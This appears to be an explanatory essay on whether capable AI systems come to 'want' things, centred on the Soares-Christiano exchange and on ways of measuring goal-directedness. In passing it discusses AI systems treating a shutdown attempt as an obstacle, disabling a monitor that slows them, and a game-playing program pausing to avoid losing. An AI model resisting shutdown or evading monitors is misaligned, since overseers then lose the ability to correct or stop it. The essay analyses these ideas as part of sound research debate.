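# Would it be surprising for an AI system to be capable without wanting anything?

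## The claim and the exchange it came from

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have long disagreed about whether a machine can become very capable without behaving as though it wants things. This matters to them because a system that pursues an outcome and works around obstacles might also work around the people trying to correct it or switch it off. By 2023, millions of people were using language models such as GPT-4, which could write programs and explain physics but showed little sign of wanting anything. They did nothing until someone typed a question. Some observers took this as evidence against the older fears and asked when the people who had expected "agents" (systems that pursue goals) would change their minds.

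One of those people was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He replied in November 2023 that the models of the day wanted little because they could not yet do much of a certain kind of work, and that they would want more as they became able to do more of it. Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher in the field, told him this was wrong. Their argument is still the clearest statement of what the two sides disagree about, and it depends on a handful of technical terms.

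### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first adjust the numbers until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well, then usually train it further to follow instructions. To produce an answer, a program picks one word or fragment according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

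Reinforcement learning is one way to do the further training. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the developers' software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people judging which of two answers they prefer, or from a result, such as winning a game or writing a program that passes its tests. When the score comes from a result, training reinforces any method that achieves it.

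On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To let it act, developers put an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold feeds the model observations, stores the model's notes, carries out the actions the model chooses and prompts it for the next one. AutoGPT, a popular experiment from spring 2023, was a scaffold. A user typed in a goal, and the program kept calling the model until the model's output indicated that the goal had been achieved or the user stopped the program.

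A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and requires overcoming unforeseen obstacles. Soares's examples were large engineering projects of a new kind and a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Such tasks are hard because small error rates compound. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair a mistake will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Since nobody completes long tasks flawlessly, a worker who finishes them must be noticing and fixing mistakes. Researchers now often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

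*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable independent work on long tasks. Persistence and adaptability are close to what Soares meant by wanting. The researchers built small artificial tests of each skill. Scores on a simple adaptability test, borrowed from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems for AI systems to fix. The researchers call the results preliminary, and better models tend to do better on most tests, so the high correlation does not show that adaptability causes higher SWE-bench scores.

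### The post of 24 November 2023

Soares made his case in a short essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site where much of the AI safety field debates in public. He apologised for the essay's vagueness and wrote that its point seemed to him "almost tautological".

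Soares starts the essay from two observations that he expected readers to share. AI was not very good at long-horizon tasks, and it did not show much behaviour that looked like wanting. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact, "two sides of the same coin". He used "wanting" to mean a pattern that an outsider could observe, a system's tendency to bring about one outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he made no claim about feelings or anything else inside the system. An AI that began to succeed at long tasks without beginning to have more wants in this sense would be, he wrote, "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". His reason was that events keep disrupting plans, so anything that reaches a distant target must keep correcting its course towards it.

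Soares treated wanting as a matter of degree throughout. A chess program that can win however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, and he counted this as a limited form of want-like behaviour. He thought the gap between such a program and a system that wants things in earnest was already closing. He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers trained it towards.

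The claim is attractive as an answer to the people asking for a change of mind, because if ability at long tasks and wanting develop together, a model that has neither is no evidence against those who expected both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the point well in a review he posted under Soares's post in December 2024. A person worried about catastrophe is relieved that language models do not try hard to accomplish long-range goals by themselves, while an investor who hopes for an AI that can found and run a company is disappointed by the same fact. Byrnes wrote that anyone who fixes the investor's problem makes the other person's worse. He still voted against including the post among the best of its year, because he found it unclear what the post was arguing for and against, and thought that many commenters had misunderstood it.

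### Christiano, Kokotajlo and "any capability"

Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, and had then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with the same aim. His first comment beneath the post on LessWrong opened with a test of whether a system that is good at answering which action would produce the most X also wants X. The test is to ask it which action would produce the most Y, and see whether it keeps pursuing X or applies the same skill to the new question. Christiano doubted that a system that does the latter wants anything in the sense that arguments about AI risk depend on.

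He then argued that AI systems' lack of wants should be some reason to change one's mind, because they were getting better at longer and longer tasks. If they could do no long tasks, he wrote, it might not be evidence of anything. He asked Soares to name a task that AI would not manage before it became "want-y". He suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had made research ten times faster. He was not impressed by the foreshadowing example either, because a writer, human or machine, can decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the earlier chapters using the note.

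Christiano agreed that more powerful systems would be more likely to want things. He expected them to want reward, or something that had correlated with reward during training, and he tied this to their general competence, with no special role for long tasks. That last part puzzled Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who asked how it differed from Soares's position, since it looked to him like a stronger version of the same view.

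Christiano answered with a list of differences. He saw no compelling argument for the story about long tasks and wanted to see it turned into predictions. He also wrote that calling it a contradiction or an extreme surprise to have "any capability without 'wanting'" "looks really wrong to me". Kokotajlo replied that his own view was probably close to Soares's, but that he definitely did not endorse the view Christiano had called wrong and expected that Soares did not either. Christiano then quoted the post's sentence about long-horizon tasks. He said it strongly implied that one particular capability, success at such tasks, brings wants with it, and that this seemed wrong to him.

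Much of the confusion here comes from the word "any". "It would be surprising to have any capability without wanting" can mean that every capability, even adding two numbers, requires wants. Kokotajlo read it that way and disowned it. Christiano's follow-up shows that he was objecting to the narrower claim that a system cannot have the particular capability under discussion without wants. Soares did write that. The broader claim was introduced by a loose paraphrase and dropped within two replies.

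The narrower disagreement continued. Christiano pointed out that language models in scaffolds already worked around obstacles towards whatever target a user typed in, and that nobody disputed this. A person who dislikes what such a system wants can type in something else. He suspected that the argument relied on an unacknowledged change in the meaning of "want". A system that completes a long task is first said to have wanted to complete it, by definition, and then "want" is used in a stronger sense to claim that a system that wants things will undermine its overseers' tests and safety measures. Kokotajlo thought it a mistake to include human helplessness in the definition. He proposed first establishing that ability at long tasks goes along with wanting, and then arguing about whether people will be able to see and control the wants. A commenter objected that it would then be better just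 to show people examples of language-model agents achieving goals and warn that these agents would become more competent. Kokotajlo answered that he was already telling people almost exactly that.

### Three versions of the claim

The participants, then, were discussing at least three different statements, and the evidence that would count against each is different.

The *broad claim* is that any capability without wants would be surprising. Nobody in the exchange defends it. Christiano rejects it, and Kokotajlo says he doesn't hold it and guesses that Soares doesn't either. That is a good guess, because Soares's post starts from the observation that the AI of 2023 could do a fair amount while wanting little. He probably wouldn't have used this as a premise if he thought the combination was close to impossible. A pocket calculator refutes the broad claim, but this doesn't weaken Soares's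 position.

Soares asserts the *long-task claim*, that success at long-horizon tasks without behavioural wants would be a contradiction or an extreme surprise. Christiano denies it. Kokotajlo is usually counted on Soares's side, but in the thread he never adopts the words "contradiction" or "extreme surprise". When pressed, he falls back on the weaker claim in the post's title, that ability at long tasks *correlates* with wanting.

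That correlation is the third version, and it is far weaker. Write L for "succeeds at long-horizon tasks" and W for "has behavioural wants", and treat both for a moment as yes-or-no matters. The correlation requires only that wants be more common among systems that succeed than among systems that fail:

P(W | L) > P(W | not L)

The long-task claim requires that systems which succeed without wants be absent or nearly so:

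P(not W | L) = 0, or very close to it

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of the systems that fail at long tasks have wants, and 60 per cent of those that succeed do. Wants and success would then be correlated, but four in ten successful systems would be counterexamples to the long-task claim. Christiano could accept the correlation without accepting anything like that claim. He comes close to accepting the correlation, since he expects wants to become more likely as systems become more competent, and more competent systems will generally be better at long tasks.

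The long-task claim also contains two different kinds of claim. One is that success without wants is a contradiction, which depends only on what the words mean and can't be tested by experiment. The other is that such success would be extremely surprising, which is a prediction about the world, so it is fair to ask Soares, as Christiano did, what he would expect to see. The post leaves both readings open. Soares's reason, in the next sentence, is only that stubbornly returning to a target is "probably" the way to succeed, which would support a prediction but hardly show a contradiction.

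### The restatement of 2025

Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where both work, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its third chapter is about how machines come to want things. In *Learning to Want*, on the book's companion website, they write that building AIs capable of "sufficiently impressive things" will "tend to" make those AIs want things. The meaning of "want" has hardly changed since 2023. They mean that the AI will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes and adapt when circumstances change, and they leave open whether it will have anything like human feelings.

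The rest of the sentence has changed a good deal. "Tend to" is much milder than "contradiction", though the authors also list whether more advanced AIs *must* want things among the questions the printed chapter takes up, so they may still hold the stronger view. "Sufficiently impressive things" has replaced long-horizon tasks and is vaguer. A critic of the 2023 version could look for a system that finished long projects and showed no wants, but a defender of the 2025 version can reply that any such example was not impressive enough. The new sentence also presents wants as an effect. In a note on Sable, the fictional AI whose story fills the middle of the book, the authors summarize the chapter as saying that training AIs to be effective also trains them to develop drives that might look from outside like wanting. This is a claim about how training works, so it can be tested by looking at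 what training produces, whereas the 2023 phrase "two sides of the same coin" did not depend on any process.

The later version also goes further in places. In *The Road to Wanting*, a longer supplement to the chapter, Soares and Yudkowsky describe want-like behaviour as integral to steering the world successfully, and find a very simple form of it in a house thermostat. In answer to the objection that AIs merely predict the next word, they say it is likely that even training for pure prediction, rather than on tasks, would eventually induce a system to steer as well. This is the closest either author comes to the broad claim, but it is still some way short of it, because some capabilities, such as recognising a face in a photograph, involve no steering of the world.

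*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, raises an objection to the book close to Christiano's. It calls the third chapter's argument subtle and describes it as the view that an AI has no wants of its own but that we can reason about it as though it did. The blogger objects that in later chapters Soares and Yudkowsky "go all in" and treat the AI as having preferences and acting in its own interest. The blogger thinks that a computer follows instructions, and that goal-directed behaviour is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. Soares and Yudkowsky could accept most of that, since they too trace the behaviour to training and define wanting by what a system does, but they could not accept that it makes the behaviour any less dangerous.

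## What it means for an AI system to want something

Christiano suspected that "want" changes meaning partway through Soares's argument. Checking this requires a separate name for each possible meaning and an observation that would show whether a system wants things in that sense.

### Four senses of "want"

*Felt desire* is desire as a conscious experience, like the pull a thirsty person feels toward a glass of water. Researchers have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. A language model's sentence about longing to be free is weak evidence of it, because the model learned from text in which people write such sentences. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares guesses that AI systems will not share the details of human emotional makeup. His argument does not depend on felt desire.

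Some philosophers also define desire without mentioning feelings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on a wide range of them, language models in scaffolds can have both. One such theory defines desire entirely by how a system is disposed to behave and process information. A theory that ties desire more closely to the inner workings of human minds may give a different answer.

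Soares uses "want" to mean a *behavioural want*, a tendency to bring about one outcome "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". This suggests two experiments, one that changes the system's starting point and one that puts an obstacle in its way. *Machine wanting* (2013) likewise treats plasticity and persistence as the marks of goal direction, but it also requires a particular mechanism. It holds that wants are physical things, which pure logic can never produce, and that a goal-directed system consists of a small entity moving inside a larger field that steers it. Soares's definition has no such requirement, so a machine could satisfy it through any mechanism.

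A *task want* is a behavioural want that comes from the current instruction and is replaced when the instruction changes. Changing the instruction is therefore a way to detect one. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to speed up a program, and it works around a missing library to do so. If the user then asks it to make the program easier to read, even if that makes it slower, and the assistant is just as resourceful in doing so, its pursuit of speed was a task want.

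A *standing want* is a behavioural want that persists across instructions and situations. To show one, an experimenter has to vary the instructions, including some that conflict with the suspected want, and still find the same outcome. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a protocol that comes close to this, called FIT-Eval. It scores how stable a system's goal remains under ambiguity, over many turns, and when someone tries to redirect the system. A high score would not be enough to show a standing want, though, because a task want can also be stable under these conditions. A customer-service model, for example, may keep following its developer's instructions however hard a user tries to redirect it, but drop the goal as soon as the developer rewrites those instructions.

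A standing want isn't necessarily sinister, and a system that has one won't necessarily try to keep it from changing. A commenter on Soares's post observed that a few human goals, such as getting enough calories and staying warm, last from infancy, while many others come and go without people trying to preserve them. For example, a person who loves daily walks may lose interest in them one year and not mind.

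### The definition applied to simple cases

Soares's definition gives fairly sensible results on a range of familiar things, though "wide" is doing a lot of work in it.

| Case | Outcome it tends towards | Obstacles it gets past | Obstacles that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | Lower ground | None | Any hollow on the way down |
| Thermostat | A house between 70°F and 74°F | Hot and cold weather | A stuck thermometer |
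| Digger wasp | A cricket in the burrow | Someone moving the cricket once | In one colony, someone moving it every time |
| Calculator | The answer to whatever sum someone enters | None | A mistyped digit |
| Chess program | Checkmate | Any legal reply | Someone removing the pieces |
| Soares's blender | Blended apples | The wrong fruit, an empty jug, no power | Unspecified |
| Person | A meal, among much else | An empty fridge, a closed shop | Whatever the person cannot notice or overcome |

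Rocks and calculators don't want anything in a meaningful sense. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement on wanting, Soares and Yudkowsky say they would start to think differently about an object that kept changing course on its way down a mountain to avoid getting stuck in high ravines. Rocks don't do this. A calculator gives the right answer for many inputs, but it doesn't act to bring about any particular outcome, and if someone enters the wrong numbers, it adds them just the same.

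A thermostat wants something in the thinnest sense. It keeps a house within a few degrees of a set temperature through all sorts of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, below its set temperature, it will run the heater indefinitely, however hot the house becomes. The thermostat was controlling the thermometer's reading all along, but nobody could have known that while the reading still rose and fell with the temperature of the house.

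The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, inspects the burrow, then pulls the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times with the same result. Writers have often told this story to show that an animal that seems purposeful may be running a fixed routine. Many leave out that when Fabre tried another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Soares and Yudkowsky include this, and they admit that the cleverer wasp may have had slightly less rigid reflexes and no real understanding. The behavioural definition of wanting doesn't depend on whether the wasp understood, but the number of obstacles the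 experimenter tries does matter, because after a single trial the wasps of both colonies would have looked equally determined.

Soares borrows the example of a blender from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked. The example works because the blender overcomes very different obstacles, whereas spitting out oranges alone would require only a fruit detector.

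### The chess program

Chess programs are the hardest of these cases to classify. A strong one can checkmate almost any opponent by planning many moves ahead, so it meets Soares's definition about as well as anything does. A commenter on his post pointed out that the same program does nothing if someone flips the board over, swaps the pieces mid-game or refuses to carry out its moves. The commenter argued that this leaves Soares two options. He can say the program wants to win, but then we can't infer anything about how an AI will behave in the real world from what it wants. Or he can deny that it wants to win, but then an AI can make long plans without wanting anything.

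*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same objection with more examples. A chess program does not bait weak opponents into mistakes, protest at an illegal move or look for more games to win. It does not even recognise that the positions it receives belong to one game. The post grants that "trying to win" describes the program well if one considers only legal moves. But many different goals would produce the same legal moves, only a few of them would look like trying to win in other situations, and nothing in the training favours those few. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, replied beneath the post that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous.

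The disagreement is easier to resolve if we distinguish a want's *scope* from its *strength*. The scope is the set of obstacles the system notices and acts on. The strength is how reliably the system reaches the outcome despite those obstacles. A chess program's want is extremely strong but has a tiny scope. A hungry cat's want for food is much weaker, since a closed tin will stop the cat, but it has a wider scope. The cat will respond to a shut door, a rival cat, a high shelf and an owner who is still asleep.

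An obstacle can fall outside the scope of what a system wants because the system cannot detect it or has no action that would help. Both are true of the chess program when someone sweeps the pieces off the board, since it only receives positions and outputs moves, and no move would stop the person. A system may also detect an obstacle, be able to prevent it, and let it happen, like a player who is winning but helps pack up the board because the train has arrived. Only this kind of restraint would be reassuring in a more capable system, and the chess program's passivity is not evidence for or against it.

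A small change in the available actions can have a large effect on what a system does. One program that learned to play video games became well known for pausing Tetris to avoid losing. It could do this because the pause button was among its outputs. Another commenter on Soares's post made the same point about chess. A system that could refuse a game might well learn to do so, because that is the easiest way never to lose.

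The commenter who posed the dilemma was right that we can learn very little about conduct in the world from the strength of a want, but this is because the chess program's want is so narrow. It doesn't follow that a want of wide scope would be equally uninformative. The length of chess plans is not much of a problem for the long-task claim either, because the rules of chess fix in advance every kind of event that can disrupt a plan, whereas Soares was writing about tasks in a world where nobody can list them all. But chess does show that planning far ahead doesn't by itself give a want wide scope. This is a real problem for Soares, because the part of his post that worries people is about scope. He writes that to an AI of the kind he describes, a human who tries to shut it down is "just another wrench", meaning one more obstacle to remove, but the strength of the AI's want for its target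 does not establish this.

### Predicting a system by its desires

Soares's usage resembles an older idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the reason to speak of a system's desires is that doing so helps predict the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, summarise the three "stances" Dennett thought an observer could take. From the physical stance, one studies a system's physical properties. From the design stance, one predicts it from how it was built to work. From the intentional stance, one assigns it beliefs and desires and works out what a rational agent with them would do. Predicting a chess program from the physical stance would mean tracing currents through a chip. It is much easier to suppose that the program wants to protect its queen or believes that a bishop is under threat, an example of Dennett's that *Anthropomorphism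 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a graded version of the idea, in which a system has a mental state to the extent that ascribing the state predicts its behaviour. This fits well with Soares's view that wanting comes in degrees, but the two tests can give different results. A man who wants to learn the violin but gives up whenever the practice becomes hard will rarely bring about the outcome, so by Soares's definition he hardly wants it. Yet ascribing the desire to him predicts much of his behaviour, such as continuing to sign up for lessons. By Dennett's test, a system can therefore want something even if it is bad at getting it.

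Testing predictions can also show where a want stops applying. Saying that a chess program "wants to win" predicts its moves very well, but wrongly predicts that it will do something about an opponent who illegally takes its rook off the board. A more accurate description is that it "wants to reach checkmate by legal moves". This kind of correction is harder with language models, because a desire that perfectly explains what a model does in one conversation may be useless for predicting what it does in the next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

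Philosophers dispute whether a system that we can predict in this way really has desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. Little in the dispute between Soares and Christiano depends on the answer, because "it wants to finish the job" can correctly predict that a system will disable a monitor that slows it down, whether or not the desire is real.

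### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

They begin with a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. For every average score that a system could achieve, they take the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that achieves this average and is otherwise as random as possible. This produces a family of models of someone pursuing the goal, from hopeless to perfect, with no assumptions beyond the level of success. The measure uses whichever model in the family predicts the real system best:

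MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here s is what the system observes, d is the choice it makes, n is the number of options it has, and π′ is a model from the family. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right at random. Suppose that the mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model in the family does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting each choice with a coin toss would average log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always flees the cheese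 also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They note that adding a minus sign to the score in such cases would fix this.

The measure can also separate a task want from a standing want, if the observer chooses the variables carefully. Suppose two robots can each fetch either cheese or olives, and their owner tosses a coin to decide which to ask for. One robot brings whatever the owner asks for, and the other always brings cheese. If the observer records only which food arrives, the obedient robot scores 0, because it brings each food half the time and assuming it prefers one of them predicts its choices no better than chance. The robot that always brings cheese scores 0.69. If the observer also records the request, the obedient robot scores 0.69 too, because "it wants to bring what the owner asked for" now predicts every trip. MacDermott and colleagues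 note more generally that one can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of instruction-following systems only by including the instruction.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its choices cannot affect. A chess program therefore scores zero for keeping people's hands off the board, however high it scores for checkmate, which is consistent with the idea of scope. In a small experiment on a grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. Perfect policies scored lower as the target grew, because success is weaker evidence of aiming when many ways of acting would succeed. This modestly supports Soares, since it implies that success at a hard task is stronger evidence of wanting than success at an easy one.

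MEG has serious limits, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The score depends on which variables the observer chooses. If they include the system's own actions, any policy that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 6.93 for ten, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. The measure also covers only the conditions the observer has sampled. A thermostat tested only while its thermometer worked would seem to control the temperature of the house.

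### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems of this kind make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well some formal model fits a system. In one of their variations on the mouse example, the maze contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. We also cannot tell whether a stone has a goal, because it cannot move, or whether a mouse does if a black hole will swallow it whichever way it goes.

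These cases are weaker objections to MEG than they might seem. In all three, every way of acting earns the same utility, so the most random policy that earns it chooses actions uniformly at random, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum score in the maze without cheese, so every behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. That is correct, but the sensible conclusion is that we can't learn what the mouse wants from such a maze, and that an experimenter would need to add cheese to find out.

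Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but other descriptions will always fit everything the mouse has done so far. The cliff experiment had the same problem. The policies headed for the nearest target squares, so they looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular, even though the rest of the enlarged target would have earned the same reward.

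Abel and colleagues argue more generally that before anyone can say whether a system is an agent, they have to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. They call these decisions a reference frame and regard the choice of frame as arbitrary. Some goal can be found to fit any behaviour. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the "goal" of outputting 20°.

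Goal-directedness can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable, as speed is. Once people agree on an outcome, a set of starting points and a set of obstacles, they can check whether a system keeps reaching the outcome, and they should get the same answer. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive usefulness, Dennett's criterion, might help in choosing between frames. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are explicit about their assumptions.

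*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with most of these choices fixed. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its steps became less accurate as the mazes got larger and had more walls. But when the researchers mirrored or rotated a maze, or swapped the start with the goal, they found no significant change in performance. The model also fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way, and it reached the goal in all of those runs. This is a behavioural want on a small scale, and most likely a task want, since the prompt named the goal.

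Less expectedly, the model sometimes picked up a key that had no use. It did so in 17% of runs when there was no door, and 75% of its rare wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes with no key. This could be the beginning of a standing want for keys, but the prompt had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have been preparing for a door that wasn't there. Removing the explanation and changing the task would help show which interpretation is right.

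Arghal and colleagues warn that behaviour alone can mislead, because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. From inside the model, they decoded a rough map of the maze, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Rajcic and Søgaard are doubtful about searching for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. But a network that sorts points into groups has no obstacles to get past, so it is a poor test of whether an agent's goals can be detected by looking inside it.

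The choice of frame matters for Soares's claim because he doesn't specify in his definition how wide a "wide" variety of obstacles has to be. If it means the obstacles that come up during a long task, then any system that reliably finishes such tasks has a behavioural want by definition. The long-task claim is then true, but it doesn't predict how the system will respond to a new instruction or a person reaching for the off switch. If those count as obstacles too, the claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

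## The argument that long tasks require wants

Soares gives his reasons for the long-task claim in a few informal sentences of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed, a system has to get past those obstacles.
3. Getting past obstacles of many kinds, and heading for the same end each time, is what having a behavioural want means.
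4. A system that reliably succeeds at long tasks therefore has behavioural wants.

The claim that long tasks meet unforeseen obstacles is empirical, and it isn't true of every long task. A computer that adds up a million numbers performs a million steps, each building on the one before, and none of them is unexpected. Soares has in mind tasks in a "large, unobserved, surprising world". Someone building a new kind of bridge, for example, may find that the ground is softer than the survey suggested, or that a part that passed every test cracks in cold weather.

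Success requires getting past these obstacles almost by definition, since we wouldn't call something an obstacle if it made no difference to the project. But the system doesn't always have to overcome them itself. A colleague may step in, or the trouble may pass. A generous safety margin can also make trouble harmless before it arises. For example, an engineer who makes every beam in a bridge twice as strong as necessary doesn't need to react when traffic is heavier than expected.

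The argument treats getting past obstacles to reach an end as wanting that end by definition, so no experiment could refute the link. Here the end is completing a task, so the system only has to want to complete that task to meet the definition. It doesn't follow that the system has any wants that persist from one task to the next.

The word "reliably" also matters, because a system that finishes one long task has only got past the obstacles that happened to come up. Soares's definition requires a wide variety of obstacles, so the evidence has to come from many attempts in which different things go wrong.

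The argument depends on an empirical premise, so it can show at most that success at long tasks without wants would be surprising. The degree of surprise depends on how often things go wrong and whether a system can cope without correcting its course.

### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

Suppose a task has n steps. At each step, an error or obstacle arises with probability q, and the system recovers from it with probability r. A step ruins the task only if trouble arises and the system fails to recover, which has probability q(1 − r). The chance of getting through all the steps is therefore

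success = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

For a task of 1,000 steps, this gives:

| Chance of trouble at each step (q) | Chance of recovering (r) | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 90% |

In a task of about a thousand steps, a system that runs into trouble once in a hundred steps will do so about ten times. It will almost never finish if it can't recover, but it will usually finish if it recovers 99% of the time. A system that never recovers does just as well if it runs into trouble a hundred times less often. The success rate depends only on q(1 − r), where q is the chance of trouble at each step and r is the chance of recovering from it, so an observer who knows only the success rate can't tell the two systems apart.

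A system that recovers from setbacks seems to want much more than one that avoids them. The first keeps returning to its target, which is what Soares means by wanting. The second is more like a very good clock, which keeps time for years but does nothing when a cog breaks.

The clock-like system is possible, but whether it is realistic depends on whether problems come from the system or from the world. Training can reduce a system's own mistakes, perhaps to almost none, but it can't stop a supplier from going bankrupt. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting an obstacle like that, and a system makes no mistakes of its own but can't recover from any obstacle. It will finish a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 10,000-step task less than 0.005% of the time. If it could recover from 99% of the obstacles, it would finish the longer task 90% of the time. Where q depends on the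 world, only recovery helps. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger for tasks in an unpredictable environment than for tasks that are merely long.

The formula leaves out the extra operations that recovery takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and each extra operation can itself fail. The formula also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, but several of the experiments below found that it does for language models.

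In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied long tasks with no outside obstacles. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs entirely right.

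Sinha and colleagues also give a formula for how far a system can get if it never corrects itself. A system that gets each step right with probability p can complete H steps with an overall success rate of s, where

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, a task can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. A small improvement in accuracy per step, from 99.9% to 99.99%, makes the achievable task ten times longer.

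In a harder version of the test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and the next best model managed 432. The test scored only the final sum, so GPT-5 may have corrected some of its own errors as it reasoned. But a pocket calculator could add the same numbers without correcting itself or wanting anything. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real long-horizon work, which involves many possible actions and many sources of error.

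Sinha and colleagues also tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, by adding errors to the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. They suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have made the reasoning models aim at success instead of continuing whatever text came before, which would be a step towards wanting. Or the models may do better simply because they no longer see their earlier reasoning, which would not be such a step.

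### What success rates can show

Several researchers have tried to infer how agents fail from how their success rates drop as tasks get longer. The data come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran language models in scaffolds on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each task would take a skilled person.

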